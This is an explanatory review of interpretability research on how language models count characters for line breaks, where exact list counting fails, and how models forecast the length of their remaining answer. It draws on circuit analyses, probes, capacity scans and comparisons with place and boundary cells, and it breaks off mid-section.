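Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the last line break by default and moves a fixed share α to each token after it. After j tokens, the line break still has a share of 1 − αj. If the head extracts nothing from the line break and the length from every other token, its output is

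(1 − αj) · 0 + α · (length₁ + … + length_j) = α · (characters so far)

If each word of "element with atomic number 13, also called" is one token, the token lengths, including leading spaces, are 7, 5, 7, 7, 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 42. If each token takes a share α = 0.05 of the attention, the line break keeps 0.65 and the output is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1. The method fails after 1/α = 20 tokens, because the line break has no attention left to give up.

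The heads in Claude's first layer also use the line break as a default target, but each works over a different part of the line. For about the first four tokens, one of them attends only to the line break, adding to the directions for 5 to 20 characters and subtracting from those for 30 to 80. Later it spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once none of its attention is on the line break, its output indicates about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The head then corrects this estimate for token length. Tokens shorter than four characters shift it towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more shift it upwards. While attention is split between the line break and later tokens, the output is a blend of these cases.

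A head generally estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens it can detect by the average token length, about four characters, and correcting for unusually short or long tokens. A single head saturates early because it can't distinguish 10 tokens from 30 once its attention has left the line break. Other heads change over later stretches of the line and cover the rest.

This division of labour also bends the curve. The output of each head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, but these lines point in different directions, so the sum of the outputs changes direction as one head after another takes over. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer can use this estimate and the token lengths, and 11 heads from both layers reach 0.97. The researchers left out the feed-forward networks, which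 affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads did.

### How the model finds the space left

The model represents the line width at line breaks, where another family of features responds to the number of characters since the previous break. A partly different set of heads computes this number. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines several lines into one width. It may use the longest line so far or give more weight to recent lines.

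The model determines how close the end of the line is by comparing the character count at the current token with the line width at the last line break. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads make this comparison in their attention scores, where the query from the current token carries the count and the key from the line break carries the width.

A plain circle is enough to show how this works. Let the count i lie at the angle iφ and the width k at the angle kφ. If the head turns the count by a further angle εφ before comparing the two, the score is

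cos((k − i − ε)φ)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters are left. With ε = 8, this happens at 42 characters in a line of 50 and at 112 in a line of 120. A head can't detect this point with a straight-line code, because it could only multiply the character count by the line length. A count of 42 in a line of 50 gives 2,100, but so does a count of 21 in a line of 100, where most of the line is still empty.

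The measurements agree with this explanation. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are most alike when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head's weights transform these directions, the similarity between each count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

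A single boundary head cannot distinguish every amount of space left; one, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses about three heads in a layer, each with a different offset. That head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, a second head's when 5 to 15 are left, and a third's when 10 to 20 are left. The sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance, and the values for the space left are evenly spaced along it. Erasing these two dimensions again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. In the aluminum example, the researchers could also change the prediction by replacing the state with the average one for a different amount of space.

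### Whether the next word fits

The features for the space left appear about a third of the way through the network and do not depend on the next word. Some later features activate only when the likely next word is too long to fit, and they make a line break more probable. Others activate when the word just fits and make a break less probable.

Gurnee and colleagues examined this comparison about 90% of the way through the network. They averaged the states for each amount of space left and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If the space left i lies along a direction u and the word length j along a perpendicular direction v, both of length one, then the state contains i·u + j·v, and

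(v − u) · (i·u + j·v) = j − i

The line should break when the result is positive, as it is for "aluminum" (9 − 8 = 1) but not for "tin" (4 − 8 = −4). All the cases that need a break therefore lie on one side of a plane. This is a simplification, because the model's two curves are slightly bent.

On real text, a plane fitted to the averages separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.91. This means that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen position where the line should break scored higher than a randomly chosen position where it shouldn't. Some errors arise because the model guesses the wrong next word, and others because the plane uses only three dimensions.

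The researchers found no sign that the model uses a more thorough method, which would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit and give the total to the line break. That method would leave the relative odds of the words that fit unchanged, but near the end of a line, the model's predictions differed considerably from those for the same text without line breaks. The researchers also don't know how the model handles long words that consist of several tokens.

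The space left at the end of a line limits which word can start the next one. If eight characters were free, the next word must need more than eight, or it would have fitted. The model has features for the space left at the end of the previous line, which could help it predict the next word.

### Making the model lose count

If the count depends on heads that attend to the last line break, a false target should disrupt it. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of these heads also attend to "@@". In git diffs, which record changes to source code, this string separates a header from the text, so counting from there can make sense. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads split their attention between it and the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a break.

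They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. A line break remained the most likely next token with most of them. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly strings used in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the earlier line break also tended to reduce the probability of a new one more. This is only a correlation, but the researchers had predicted the effect of "@@" from the behaviour of the heads.

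The string also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. The model's answer depended on the length of the text after the "@@", even when the researchers swapped the order of the options. They compare this with visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. In both cases, a normally useful cue leads to a wrong estimate when it appears in the wrong place.

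### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and trained linear probes on every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three dimensions |
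|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter, particularly how much wrapped text they contain. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts breaks. The probes recovered the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted only slightly more than half as many breaks correctly.

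The best layers came later than in Claude, and three dimensions, rather than six, held most of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, dictionary features again had hill-shaped tuning curves, with peaks spread over almost the whole line. However, every line had the same maximum width, so a count of 100 always meant that 50 characters were left. These results therefore can't show whether the features and probes track the count or the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width.

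*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) varied the line width from 1 to 300 characters. Llama-3.1-8B placed its first line break an average of 13.5 characters from the correct position. When the researchers erased the three main directions of the count manifold in layer 5, the error rose sharply at every width they tested. Llama therefore uses a similar curve, but much less precisely than the aluminum example would require.

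### Brackets, indentation and tables

Other counts in text, such as the nesting depth of brackets in code and the row and column numbers of table cells, pose similar problems. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude for particular rows and columns, and on larger tables the row and column numbers formed rippled curves like the character count.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they trained probes to identify its value and counted how many dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance between the average states.

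| Quantity | Values | Probe accuracy on new data | Dimensions for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 53% to 57% | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 98% to 99.6% | 1 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 75% to 82% | 1 to 4 |
| Code indentation | 0 to 5 | 94% to 95% | 1 to 3 |

They conclude that models form clean one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns because the current token is enough to determine the value. Quantities that require information from several tokens, such as indentation and table rows, have more complicated representations. The averages for the order of magnitude of written numbers in web text did not form an ordered curve.

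The result for brackets is weaker than this summary suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, the average state for depth 0 differs from the rest, but the average states for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One dimension holds most of the variance because it separates "no brackets" from "some brackets", which isn't counting. The probes reached 99% accuracy on their training data but little more than half of that on new data. The current token probably doesn't determine the depth either, since a closing bracket can be the same token at depth 1 and at depth 7. Many of the features shared between tasks also respond mainly to zero, so they mark the start of a structure rather than a position within it.

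The attention heads resemble Claude's more closely. Bassi and Tomar measured how much each head rearranges the distances between the averages, on a scale where zero means no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and between 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels in order. But they did not look for a second quantity that these heads might compare with the indentation, so they haven't shown that the heads work like boundary heads.

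When the researchers replaced a token's state along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value, the accuracy of the probes for brackets, indentation, rows and columns fell by 26 to 83 percentage points. Replacing the state along random directions made almost no difference, so the information is concentrated in the three main directions. The researchers did not check whether the models' output changed.

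Behavioural tests suggest that models struggle to use positions in large tables. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three models tables of 256 cells, written row by row or column by column. The models had to find the row with a given value in one column and report its value in another. In tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, they scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row format. In tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column format. With row-by-row text, the models tended to find the right row but the wrong column, and with column-by-column text they tended to do the opposite.

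This does not necessarily conflict with Bassi and Tomar's finding that probes identified columns better than rows in tables written row by row. Their tables had at most nine columns, and a probe only has to read the column number. To answer Ma and colleagues' questions, a model also has to match that number with the right heading, which may be dozens of cells away. Claude does something comparable when it breaks lines, because it has to align the character count with the line width. Bassi and Tomar did not test for such a step in tables.

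### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track the character count to place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They compare the features that track the space left to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded 629 place cells in five rats as they searched for food in four boxes of up to 8.75 square metres. The areas in which cells fired were small and numerous near the walls, and larger and fewer further away. Their width along a given axis grew in proportion to the distance from the nearest wall on that axis. The increase in size offset the drop in number, so about 15% of the cells were active wherever the rat was. Claude's count features also widen with distance from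 the last line break, and for most counts about two are active.

A rat's firing areas shrink again as it approaches the opposite wall, but the tuning curves of the count features keep widening towards 150 characters. One reason may be that a line's right edge has no fixed position. The rat can see both walls, but the model has to infer the edge from earlier lines.

Tanni and colleagues link the size of the firing areas to vision. They reconstructed what the rats saw and found that the cells' activity changed fastest where the view changed fastest, with a correlation of 0.60. This explanation does not apply to the model, which receives one token at a time throughout the line. Place cells also differ from count features in how many areas they cover. Across the four boxes, 85% of place cells fired in more than one area, while each count feature responds to a single range of counts.

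Claude's boundary heads resemble boundary cells in their flexibility, though the comparison also has a serious gap. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* (Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues, 2014) found that inserting a barrier gave most cells that fired near the edge of a box another firing area. The cells typically responded to a drop as they did to a wall. Claude's boundary heads can also work with other separators, such as double line breaks or vertical bars. Inserting "@@" resembles inserting a barrier, because the counting heads then attend to two starting points.

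But some boundary cells have no preferred distance. In *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon*, most of the cells fired less as the fish moved farther from a wall, which is a monotonic code. Each boundary head in Claude instead responds most strongly at a certain distance from the end of the line. Its response comes from comparing two internal counts, whereas a boundary cell responds to a wall that the animal can perceive.

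The order of the computation may also differ. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts how recordings in rectangular boxes led to a model in which place cells add up inputs tuned to wall distances, so place is computed from boundaries. Claude's count also starts from a boundary, the last line break, but Claude then uses the count to find the distance to the other boundary. In a line of text, place and distance from the starting edge are the same quantity, so the distinction between place cells and boundary-tuned cells is less clear than in a box.

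Place cells can also switch to a different map of the same space. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly moved a rat's box by a metre or more. Some place cells then changed their firing, and the change depended on whether the box was black or white. One count feature in Claude responds mostly in wide lines, which suggests some dependence on the setting, but another covers the same range of counts at every line width.

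### Whether the widening is logarithmic

Gurnee and colleagues showed that the tuning curves widen, but they did not fit a logarithmic or any other scale to the widths. The ranges they give for the two features on "called" are too rough to show whether the scale is logarithmic. Both features span about 20 characters, one starting at 35 and the other at 45. On a logarithmic scale, the second should span about 26.

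The task favours a scale that is close to linear, because whether a word fits depends on the difference between the line width and the character count, not their ratio. If the angle on the curve grew with the logarithm of the count, a head that turns the curve by a fixed angle would match each count with a width larger by a fixed percentage. A head that matched a count of 42 with a width of 50, leaving eight characters, would also match a count of 100 with a width of 119, leaving 19. To correct for this, the model would need a more complicated transformation than a rotation.

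T-Tech's measurements support this argument in one model. In the two main dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle advanced by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, and a straight line explained 98.3% of its variation. If the angle had followed the logarithm of the count from 1 to 150, a straight line would have explained only about 79%. Compression milder than logarithmic remains possible, because a square-root scale would give about 96%. A straight line fit less well in Gemma-2-9B (93.0%) and GPT-2 (89.4%), either because these models compress the count more or because their curves are noisier.

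Tuning curves can also widen without any compression. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over many tokens with the same true count. If the model's estimate of that count varies between lines, averaging widens the tuning curve, especially where the estimate is less certain. Time cells pose the same problem, so Cao and colleagues estimated the timing in each trial separately. A comparable analysis of the count features is missing.

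The way the model counts gives a reason to expect growing uncertainty. An estimate based on the number of tokens and their average length is off by the sum of the individual deviations. If token lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the error after j tokens is

σ · √j

This error would double between 35 and 140 characters, while a logarithmic scale would make the tuning width quadruple. The length correction in each head reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since the probes still typically miss by five characters. Measuring the widths of the ten features at 35 and 140 characters would help distinguish the explanations.

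## Why exact counting fails beyond a certain length

A model can often decide on a line break from a rough character count, because most words clearly fit on the line or clearly don't. Counting the items in a list requires an exact answer, which language models give reliably only up to a certain length. Theorists have looked for the cause in how attention heads combine information. Experiments on internal states suggest that the problem often arises later, when a model turns its count into an answer.

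### What theory says about counting

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, analyse a model that must report how often the last token of a text occurs in it. Suppose the vocabulary has m tokens, each with a vector of d dimensions. If d is at least m, every token can have its own dimension. For the text "a a b b a c c d a", an attention head that weights all tokens equally then outputs 4/9 in the dimension for "a". Multiplying by the length of nine tokens gives the count, 4. The model needs a measure of length because the same text written twice gives 8/18, which is also 4/9. A position signal such as 1/t would provide one.

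Real vocabularies are much larger than d, so the vectors of different tokens overlap. If each vector v has length one, the reading for "a" is no longer its count c_a but

c_a + Σ c_b · (v_a · v_b)

where the sum runs over all other tokens b. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, some texts of n tokens produce an error that grows at least as fast as √n.

A head can avoid this interference by attending only to the copies of "a". Each of the c copies then has a weight of 1/c, which the feed-forward network must turn back into c. As c grows, neighbouring values of 1/c become so similar that the network's width has to grow in proportion to the highest count. A model of fixed size can therefore count this way only up to some limit.

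The researchers also prove a limit that applies to any method. Let u and v be the two tokens with the most similar vectors, a distance δ apart. One text consists of N copies of u followed by another u, so the right answer is N + 1. The other consists of N copies of v followed by u, so the right answer is 1. If the network magnifies differences between inputs by at most a factor K, its two outputs differ by at most Kδ. On at least one of the texts, its error is therefore at least

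(N − Kδ) / 2

A larger vocabulary crowds the vectors together and reduces δ. For vectors no longer than R, the proof gives an upper bound on δ of 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1). With 100,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, this bound is almost 700R, which is uninformative because two such vectors can never be more than 2R apart. K is a product over all layers and can be enormous. The theorem shows that a fixed network must fail eventually, but its bounds are too loose to explain a failure at 50 items.

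Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, consider what happens when the last token of a text is repeated once more. They prove that the final internal states of the two versions become ever more similar as the text grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. A single head with even attention illustrates why. After a start marker with the value s and n tokens with the value x, its output is

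x + (s − x)/(n + 1)

The second term shrinks like the 1/t position signal, so each additional token changes the output less. Once rounding makes the two states identical, the model must give the same answer for both texts.

Google's Gemini 1.5 made errors of this kind. Barbero and colleagues asked it for the last digit of strings of ones that ended in a zero, and it began answering "one" when the strings reached about 300 digits. But a hint to check carefully helped considerably, so the model could still access the zero. When asked to count ones or repeated words, it answered 100 far more often than any other number.

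### Where models lose count

Neither theorem predicts the length at which a particular model fails. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured it with strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", starting with one item and adding one at a time. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to count for them. A model's counting capacity is the length that best separates the shorter strings, which it mostly counts exactly, from the longer ones, which it mostly gets wrong.

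One study tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes for itself before it answers). The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Every model lost count in the scans that gave a clear result.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 | 200,000 |
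| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 | 1 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 | 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | 163,000 |

Newer models don't necessarily count further. Claude Opus 4.6 has a capacity of about 620, but Claude Opus 4.7's is less than 160. The median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew about 80-fold.

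Counting accuracy drops abruptly near a model's limit. In repeated scans, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items but at most 20% of the time by 345. Accuracy typically fell this far over a range equal to a tenth of the model's capacity. Most repeated scans placed the limit within a few percent of the same length, but single scans sometimes differed by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models' limits mean little.

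Beyond the limit, some wrong answers are round numbers that the model gives regardless of the true count, and others are off by a fixed amount, often exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and asking for the number in words or as separate digits didn't remove this error. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479 items.

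A model that tracked only approximate size would lose the last digit first, so dropping the hundred fits better with a separate code for each digit, like the digit circles that Levy and Geva found for written numbers. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may also drop the hundred while writing its reasoning. Dai and Fan couldn't repeat the test on a model that answers immediately, because the ones they scanned didn't reach the lengths at which these errors appear.

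How far a model can count depends partly on the symbols and separators used, which would not matter to a counter for abstract items. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbols and separators. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the symbols and separators accounted for 6%. The rest was noise or specific to particular models. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were much closer, at 39% for models and 30% for symbols and separators. The number of tokens per item explained almost none of the variation within the 16 models.

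Dai and Fan suspect that counting capacity reflects a more general ability to keep track of a task. In a comparison of only 24 models, counting capacity correlated with estimates by the research organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete, even after allowing for general capability. However, adding counting capacity to a general capability score did not reliably improve predictions of task length.

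### The count inside six open models

To track the count across layers, Dai and Fan trained linear probes on the state at the last prompt token, using four layers of six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. Within the range that a model counts reliably, early-layer readings gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time when rounded to whole numbers. Last-layer readings were right 20 to 50 percentage points less often.

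Dai and Fan then applied the same probes to strings just beyond each model's limit. In the earliest layer they tested, the reading kept rising, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In all six models, the reading in the last layer fell as the string grew. They conclude that a weak signal of size survives in the early layers but later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

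The reversal could partly come from the probes. If the states curve like Claude 3.5 Haiku's count manifold, a linear probe's output can rise along one stretch and fall along the next while the state keeps moving forward along the curve. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, also found that their probes for list length did not work beyond their training range.

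Dai and Fan intervened on the models' internal states to test more directly what the models use. They shifted the state at the last token along the direction found with probes, sometimes by a large amount, but the answer almost never changed. Replacing the entire last-layer state with one from a prompt with a different count did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer. The answer therefore depends on other directions, which the output layer uses for number tokens. Models use the same directions when they copy a number or look one up, so these directions are used for numerical answers in general.

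The count had more influence at the items themselves. When the researchers shifted it at every item in the middle layers, three models' answers moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. Beyond the limit, the same shift had little or no effect, which supports the idea that the failure involves more than a misleading probe. The other three models hardly responded to the shift, whatever the number of items, so they may use the count in layers the researchers didn't test.

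Another experiment tested whether a model carries its count forward from item to item. For example, after a model has read 10 items, researchers replace its internal states for the last eight with those from the end of a 20-item string, then add five more items without changing the earlier text. The model should answer 15 if it recounts the text and 25 if it continues from the transplanted states. In held-out tests of such transplants, gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Transplants from a string with the same count changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the states for only the last four or fewer items also had no effect, so the running count is spread over several items.

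### Counts that don't reach the answer

Other 2026 studies found that models miscounted much shorter lists even though probes could recover the right count from their internal states. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, although probes recovered the count almost perfectly from every layer after the embeddings. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to the feed-forward network in one late layer. Reading the internal state through the model's output layer gave 12 before this network and 8 after it.

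Venkatesh concludes that this network overwrites a correct count. However, the output layer gave 12 at that point for every list of 8 to 15 words, so it wasn't producing the correct count even before the overwriting. Switching off the network did not correct the answer either. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the output of a late feed-forward network with its average over lists of different words gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and an answer off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces also corrected this model's answer for ten words, but not the smaller model's.

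*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a similar effect when models count characters, with most of the suppression in the last two layers. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) instead attributes counting errors to poor alignment between the output layer and the internal states that encode the count. A classifier identified the correct digit from the final internal state every time, while the model's output layer ranked it first only 10% of the time. Aligning the output layer's digit directions with the states raised this to 43%. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar gap in video. A model that counted repeated actions favoured a few numbers in its answers, although a probe could recover the count from its final state.

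Ait Hou and colleagues asked whether such failures share a cause. They gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5-32B counted 10 items correctly every time but 11 items only 5% of the time, because it often replaced odd numbers with nearby even ones. Gemma 2-27B made similar errors, whereas OLMo 2-32B gave a few middle-sized numbers too often and Llama 3.1-70B usually undercounted. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings use about four times as many tokens per item, so splitting items into more tokens doesn't explain the errors.

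When the models were wrong, probes still recovered the correct count 85% to 96% of the time. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward network corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. In a wider test on Qwen, this change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. So the same visible error can have different internal causes.

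These results come from short lists, and models appear to fail differently beyond their counting capacity. Just past that limit in Dai and Fan's six models, the best probes recovered the exact count at most 11% of the time, less often than the models answered correctly. A model can therefore give a wrong answer while still representing the exact count internally, or it can lose the exact count and keep only a rough measure of size. Better access to the internal count could correct the first kind of error, but it probably wouldn't extend a model's counting capacity much.

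### When written reasoning helps

In theory, reasoning should help any model count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a transformer can update its internal state only as many times in a row as it has layers. Writing down each intermediate result lets it update the count again, much as people count one item at a time.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found that reasoning made models much more accurate when the items differed from one another. They hid between 1 and 20 records, each giving a city and a score, in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. In 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, the median model always found the right total for three records in a short passage, but did so only 30% of the time for ten and never for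 twenty.

The researchers traced the difference to the way models retrieve the records. Without reasoning, certain attention heads in Qwen3-8B spread their attention over all the records when the model answered. Switching these heads off at that point changed the answer by an average of 55% of the true count, compared with 4% for random heads. With reasoning, the model listed the records one by one and focused its attention on the next record each time. The internal states at the listed items also formed clearer groups. A simple classifier could identify the running count from these states with 98% accuracy, compared with 46% from the states at the records in the original passage.

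Listing can still fail if the model misses a record. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct total for N records is

(1 − γ)^N

For 20 records, this is 82% if γ is 1% and 36% if γ is 5%. The formula helps explain why reasoning became less reliable in longer passages, where each record is harder to find.

Dai and Fan found that reasoning typically didn't help models count identical items. They compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of output tokens before their limit became clear. Giving these models four times as many tokens changed the median by only one item, and ten still didn't reach a clear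 limit.

Both results can hold because a model working through a list of cities can write down one record, find that record in the passage and continue from there. When every item is "a", the note "37" doesn't show which letter was the 37th, so the model has to find its place using the internal sense of position that the note was supposed to replace. Counting on paper is easier because a person can cross items off, whereas a model cannot mark the text it has received.

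The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. In many others, the model copied or numbered the items and then counted its own list. That list continued past the true end in 96 cases and stopped at a round number in 125, so some of the round answers come from where the model stopped writing.

Dai and Fan's tests with distinguishable steps also support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at 89 letters, could follow a chain of about 300 links between different words. In another test, 13 models had to track objects through a written series of swaps. Reasoning increased the length of the series they could handle by a median factor of 4.6, but increased their counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

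Claude Sonnet 5 could copy up to 448 identical letters exactly, so it can keep its place in a much longer uniform string than it can count. Numbering the letters while copying them should in principle let it count just as far. Dai and Fan tried few changes to the prompt, mainly adding neutral text before it and switching reasoning on, so better instructions might still raise the limit.

### Why the collapse doesn't resemble Weber's law

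Brains lose precision gradually as numbers grow, so we can calculate how quickly exact answers should disappear. Suppose an observer rounds a noisy internal value to the nearest whole number, and the noise follows a bell curve. Accuracy is 80% when the standard deviation of the noise is 0.39 and 20% when it is 1.97, about five times as large. The increase in list length needed to cause this drop depends on how fast the noise grows.

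| How the noise grows with the number of items n | Increase in n that lowers accuracy from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|
| In proportion to √n, as when independent errors add up | 26-fold |
| In proportion to n, as under Weber's law | 5-fold |
| In proportion to n², as for a position signal of 1/t | 2.2-fold |
| Typical language model in Dai and Fan's scans | 1.1-fold |

A gradual loss of precision, whether in a brain-like code or in a signal such as 1/t, is a poor explanation of the collapse by itself, because noise would have to grow with roughly the 17th power of n to produce such a sudden drop. A late processing step that stops working beyond a certain length would fit better, and Dai and Fan's interventions in the middle layers do lose their effect past the limit. The errors also differ from those in brains. A classifier reading the number neurons of Kutter and colleagues' patients mostly chose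 numbers close to the correct one, while Gemini 3.7 Flash can be wrong by exactly 100, which leaves the last digit correct.

Subitizing looks more similar, because people make almost no errors with up to about four items. Barbero and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 uses a crude form of it when it answers 100, but repeatedly answering 100 for much larger groups is closer to rough guessing.

The comparison with human counting capacity also has problems. The human limit is about four, whereas the capacities of language models range from 2 to 627 and can change severalfold with the separator. Models also receive each item as a separate token in a sequence, while people in subitizing experiments see all the dots at once. Beyond their limit, people can count one by one, with no fixed upper bound if they can mark the items. Reasoning doesn't yet give most models an equivalent way to count identical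 items in a text.

Visual memory is a closer parallel to the internal measurements. The early-layer readings in Dai and Fan's models rise more slowly beyond the limit, much as activity in the human intraparietal sulcus levels off once visual memory is full. But the last-layer readings fall, and the visual memory experiments have not shown a comparable reversal in the brain.

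## How a model estimates how much of its answer is left

After token t, the remaining output is r_t = T − t, where T is the total output length. It depends on text the model hasn't written yet, so any estimate is a forecast of the model's own behaviour. Companies that run language models want such forecasts because they help schedule many requests on the same hardware. *OUTLETS* (2026) distinguishes between static forecasts, made once before the first token, and dynamic forecasts, which change as the model writes.

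A model doesn't need a forecast to finish an answer. At each token it only has to give the end marker some probability p_t. The chance that the answer ends exactly at token T is then

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_{T−1}) · p_T

If p_t, the probability that the answer ends at token t given that it has not ended yet, were always 1/200, the expected number of tokens left would be 200 at the start and still 200 after 500 tokens, and no probe could improve on that guess. Forecasts are possible because endings are much more likely at some points than at others.

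### How predictable the length is before the answer starts

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 user prompts 200 times. For most prompts, the answer lengths roughly followed a bell curve. The mean length was about 908 tokens, and the standard deviation averaged 162 tokens. If an answer had the same chance of ending at every token, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the mean.

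Even the best possible forecast from the prompt has an average error of

σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The minimum error is about 130 tokens for these prompts, or 14% of the mean length. The percentage is similar for the Llama-3.1-8B answers that Merzouk and colleagues resampled. Shi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the model's internal states at the prompt, and its error was close to the minimum, so better probes could hardly improve forecasts made before the answer starts.

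The standard deviation σ also grew with the mean length μ, following σ = αμ + b. The slope α was between 0.11 and 0.20 in six models. The researchers explain this by treating an answer as a series of segments, such as sentences or reasoning steps. If only the segments' lengths varied, long and short ones would partly cancel out, and σ would grow with the square root of the length. If the number of segments also varies by a fixed percentage, σ grows roughly in proportion to the length.

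The variation in the models' answer lengths comes from the random choice of tokens, and it would occur even if a model had a perfect internal estimate of its average answer length. It is therefore no evidence of a noisy internal estimate that obeys Weber's law, although it resembles the proportional spread in people who tap without counting.

### Probes that read the remainder

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states contain a forecast of its answer's length. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. In two of the datasets, the model had to count up or down between 0 and a number up to 300, so the prompt determined the length of the answer. The other five contained grade-school maths, competition maths, multiple-choice questions, trivia and long reasoning problems.

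They trained two linear probes on the states from all layers at once. The prompt probe reads the state at the last prompt token and predicts the total length T. Subtracting one for each token written turns this into a countdown. The running probe reads the state at every token of the answer and predicts r_t directly, without receiving t. If the prompt probe predicts 250 tokens for an answer that ends after 200, its countdown stays 50 tokens too high, whereas the running probe can correct its estimate as the answer is written. The average errors for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths were as follows.

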